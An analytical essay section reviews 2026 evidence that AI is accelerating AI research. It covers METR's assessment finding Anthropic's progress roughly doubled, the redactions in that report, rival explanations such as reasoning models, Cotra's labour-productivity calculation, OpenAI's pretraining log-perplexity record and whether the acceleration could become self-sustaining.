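
### Two years of progress in one

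More code and faster researchers do not necessarily mean faster progress in AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

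The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At the newer rate, scores rise about as much in 12 months as they previously did in 23.

| Estimate | Recent rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
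| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. All the estimates are for well-specified tasks, and progress on work without clear answers could be slower.

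A sceptic could also attribute Anthropic's public results to one unusually good model, Mythos Preview, which scored far above the earlier trend. A single jump followed by the old rate of progress would not be an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone allow this reading, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, which is a smaller acceleration than METR's.

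Anthropic's estimates were similar. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Whether the figure reaches 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

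### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the difference. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

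Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers with the same access might have reached a different percentage.

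A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, offers a rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models also sped up once, by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Epoch AI likewise found an acceleration on three of four public measures, apparently driven by reasoning models.

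This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It less clearly explains progress a year later, which METR attributed mostly to AI even with access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and training compute. The public evidence can't settle the disagreement.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress:

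1. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If compute supplied only a third, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experimental compute is unchanged, labour must become more productive by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.
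3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the gain in labour has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, close to Cotra's tenfold, but Kwa's central estimate for the spring was only 2.5-fold. In Cotra's model, with progress split equally between compute and algorithms, a 2.5-fold gain in labour would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, even before ideas got harder to find. Either AI became much more useful between spring and autumn, or Kwa's estimate is too low, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR believes. In the spring, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help was probably too small to explain Mythos.

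Neither the index nor Cotra's calculation shows which gains came from architecture. The index measures finished models, and Cotra combines architectures with all other algorithmic improvements in one "compute multiplier". METR saw internal measurements of pretraining and may know more about where the gains came from, but its public figures would be the same whether Anthropic had found one much better network or many small fixes.

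### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models predict text, without reasoning or other post-training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a measure that companies could compare and use in shared safety standards.

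*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent, and the mathematics model gave it 47 percent.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI measured on a fixed set of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

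If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for current Transformers, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 percent of the remaining avoidable loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. For the loss to fall faster instead, OpenAI must have increased compute more quickly or found better data, algorithms or architectures, unless something in the measurement changed.

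In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses the measurement's weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the score, and the test set is small. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously in the almost three years between them. Most of that improvement came from post-training, which the measurement doesn't capture.

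The record is also evidence against the idea that reasoning models explain all the recent acceleration in AI. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so its later arrival at one company cannot explain why another company's base models suddenly improved faster. However, the record does not show that AI caused the improvement. It also does not identify gains from architecture, because a better network and a larger training run can both lower the loss. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to publish each model's training compute and data, or train old and new designs with the same resources, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a small scale.

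### Would progress keep accelerating with other inputs fixed?

None of these measurements controls for other inputs. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, and companies have also hired more researchers. Burtsev's model shows that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and a steady supply of new chips could sustain a high rate for years. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI raises research productivity by about 9 percent per index point, below the 15 percent needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

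METR found that progress went from one rate to a higher one, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires the rate to keep rising. But even a constant higher rate would require AI to contribute more each year. In Jones's growth model with r = 1, research effort must grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency to keep the growth rate constant. Suppose efficiency and research effort both used to triple every year. Doubling efficiency's growth rate means a ninefold gain each year, so effort must now grow ninefold a year too. If people and chips still supply a threefold increase, AI has to supply another threefold increase every year just to keep progress from slowing. If people and chips stopped growing, AI would have to supply the whole ninefold increase.

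METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the forecast covers a year in which companies add more chips, so it doesn't show what would happen if they added none. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much more each new model speeds up research than the last. A company could estimate this by giving comparable teams successive models while keeping their staff and experimental compute the same.
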